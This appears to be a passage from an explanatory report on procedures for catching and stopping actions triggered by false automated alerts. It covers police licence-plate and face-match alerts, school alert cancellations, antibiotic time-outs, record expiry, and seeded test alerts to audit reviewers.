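Permission to override an automated system may not be enough. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that operators may be afraid to override a recommendation that later proves correct, or may feel unqualified to question it. It gives an example from 2020, when England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could discuss the algorithm but had no power to change it.

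Fear of blame can distort the stopping rule. Suppose an officer expects 20 times as much trouble for releasing a thief as for holding an innocent driver. It is then in the officer's interest to hold the driver until the chance of theft falls below 1 in 21, or about 5%. With the harms assumed for the hatchback, the officer should release the driver as soon as it falls below 83%. Telling officers that they may release people won't close this gap unless the department also protects those who release someone for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

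Under this procedure, some guilty people will go free, and a nervous colleague might end a justified stop. Requiring a stated reason, such as "the dispatcher says the owner has the car back", would reduce the second risk. The support for this procedure comes from examples and reasoning about incentives, since there seem to be no experiments comparing teams whose members have the authority to halt an action with teams whose members don't.

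### Cancellations that reach everyone

Sending a cancellation to everyone who received the alert is necessary but not enough, because some of them may miss it. At Kenwood High School, the principal missed the cancellation of an alert that had gone to fifteen people. If each person has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others, the chance that all fifteen notice is 46%.

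A safer design also makes it hard to act on a cancelled alert, so that one person missing a message does not lead to police pointing a gun at a student. The cancellation can replace the original picture, so anyone who opens the old link sees that the alert is over. Before sending officers, a police dispatcher can ask the school's safety office whether the alert is still active. If officers are already on their way, the dispatcher can repeat the cancellation until each of them acknowledges it by radio.

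Nobody seems to have run a trial of these changes, but a school system could rehearse them cheaply by sending an alert marked as practice, cancelling it after two minutes and measuring how long the last recipient takes to learn of the cancellation.

### The antibiotic time-out

Hospitals have more experience than the police with stopping an action that began on a guess. One example is the antibiotic time-out, a scheduled review usually held 48 to 72 hours after treatment starts. The doctor reconsiders whether the patient has a bacterial infection, whether the drug is the right one and how long treatment should last.

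The timing makes sense because by then the laboratory has usually had time to grow bacteria from the patient's samples, and the doctor can see whether the patient is improving. Reviewing treatment after six hours would often mean looking at the same evidence again, while waiting two weeks would expose many patients to drugs they don't need.

This invented example uses the TREWS figure that 38% of evaluated alerts were true. Suppose 100 patients start antibiotics after an alert, and 62 of them turn out not to have sepsis or any other infection that needs treatment. Without a review, all 100 take antibiotics for seven days, which is 700 days of treatment. If doctors review all 100 on day three and stop treatment for half of the 62, they avoid 31 × 4, or 124, days of treatment. If each review takes five minutes, the reviews take about four minutes of a doctor's time for each day of treatment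 avoided.

If doctors tick the review box without thinking, they might stop treatment for only 10% of the 62. The hospital would then save about 25 days and spend 20 minutes on each day saved, although its records would still show that doctors completed every review.

Evaluations of antibiotic time-outs have had mixed results. Antibiotic use fell in some hospitals, but in others, doctors chose more appropriate drugs while days of treatment barely changed. Many of these studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced the time-out, so other changes in the same period could explain part of any difference. A good evaluation also has to count deaths and relapses, because a hospital can reduce days of treatment by stopping antibiotics too early.

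Who does the review may matter too. The doctor who started the treatment could find it harder to stop because of escalation of commitment, but another doctor would know less about the patient.

Police can schedule the same kind of review for a stop, timed for when new evidence should arrive. For the hatchback, that is when the dispatcher answers. For someone jailed because of a face match, it could be the next working day, when an employer can confirm where the person was. We can't predict from the antibiotic results how well this would work, because a doctor who stops treatment can restart it if the patient gets worse, but an officer who lets a driver go may not find them again.

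### Expiry unless someone renews

A time-out stops an action only if someone decides to stop it. With expiry, an entry lapses unless someone renews it, so stale records lapse even when reviewers have forgotten them.

How often should an agency have to renew an entry? Let $c$ be the cost of confirming that the entry is still true, $\lambda$ the chance per day that it becomes stale without anyone clearing it, and $H$ the expected harm per day from a stale entry. If the agency confirms each entry every $T$ days, a forgotten one stays on the list for about $T/2$ days on average. The cost per entry per day is then

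$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda H T}{2}, \qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda H}}$$

Suppose that phoning a car's owner costs $5, that one entry in 1,000 becomes stale and forgotten each day, and that a stale entry has a 1% chance per day of causing a wrongful stop, which does $10,000 worth of harm, so $H$ is $100. The best interval is then 10 days. With the same phone cost and rate of stale entries, the FBI's first review at 60 to 90 days would be best only if a stale entry did between about $1 and $3 of harm a day. These figures are invented, but because the interval depends on a square root, an error of a factor of four in any one of them changes the interval only by a factor of two.

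Expiry can also remove entries that are still true, when staff forget to renew them or can't reach the owner. The system could downgrade an unrenewed entry instead of deleting it, so that officers still see the plate but must confirm the record before stopping anyone. This would work like the yellow level of a likelihood alarm. The students in the chemical plant experiment repaired only 12 of 52 containers with a yellow alert, which suggests that people treat a weaker alert differently, but no one has directly tested an expiry rule with a downgrade.

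### Matching the procedure to the error

| Procedure | Wrong inference, such as a misread plate or a false face match | Stale record | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alarm | Helps people choose which alerts to act on | Helps only if it shows how old the entry is | Experiments |
| Own judgement first | Helps if the person can judge the evidence | No help | Experiments, with a partial effect |
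| Warning | May help | Helps only if it tells people to ask the source | Experiments, with inconsistent results |
| Training on failures | Helps if the training includes this failure | Same | Small experiments |
| Accountability for checking | May help | Helps if the required check is a call to the source | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Blind second reviewer | Helps, most of all with different evidence | No help unless one reviewer asks the source | Indirect |
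| Authority to stop | Shortens the action | Shortens the action | Examples only |
| Cancellation to everyone | Shortens or prevents the action | Same, if the source also corrects the record | Case reports only |
| Scheduled re-examination | Helps when new evidence is due | Helps if it includes asking the source | Mixed results from hospitals |
| Expiry unless renewed | Little help | Limits how long the entry causes alerts | Calculation only |

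Organisations mainly need independent evidence to catch wrong inferences. For stale records, they need quick confirmation at the source and an expiry date in case nobody checks. They should therefore sort their past false alerts by cause before choosing a procedure. In the Roseville audit, 1,011 alerts were misreads and, on the earlier assumption, 42 of the correct matches were out of date. If a careful reading of each plate caught 90% of the misreads, it would remove about 910 false alerts, while confirmation at the source would remove at most 42 that the reading could not catch. If better cameras cut the misreads to 20, careful reading would remove only 18 false alerts, and confirmation would become more valuable.

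### When a check becomes routine

Any of these procedures can still appear to be followed after people have stopped doing it properly. In the SCREEN trial, nurses acknowledged most alerts, but few of the flagged patients had a blood lactate test soon afterwards. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, a fifth of the students who acted on the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

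The problem probably gets worse as alerts become more reliable. A dispatcher in Roseville finds a misread in most of the photographs, and so regularly sees why the check is needed. If only 1% of alerts were false, a dispatcher who handled ten a week would see a false one about once every ten weeks, and might stop checking long before then.

An organisation could mix known false alerts in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. A police department could do this in the dispatch room, where a supervisor can withdraw a test alert before any officer hears of it. The training experiments give some reason to think that encountering false alerts would also keep people checking. If dispatchers caught 40 of 50 test alerts, the department could estimate that they catch about 80% of such errors, give or take roughly ten percentage points. The tests would have to include out-of-date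 records as well as misread plates, because a dispatcher could catch every misread without ever phoning the agency that made the entry.
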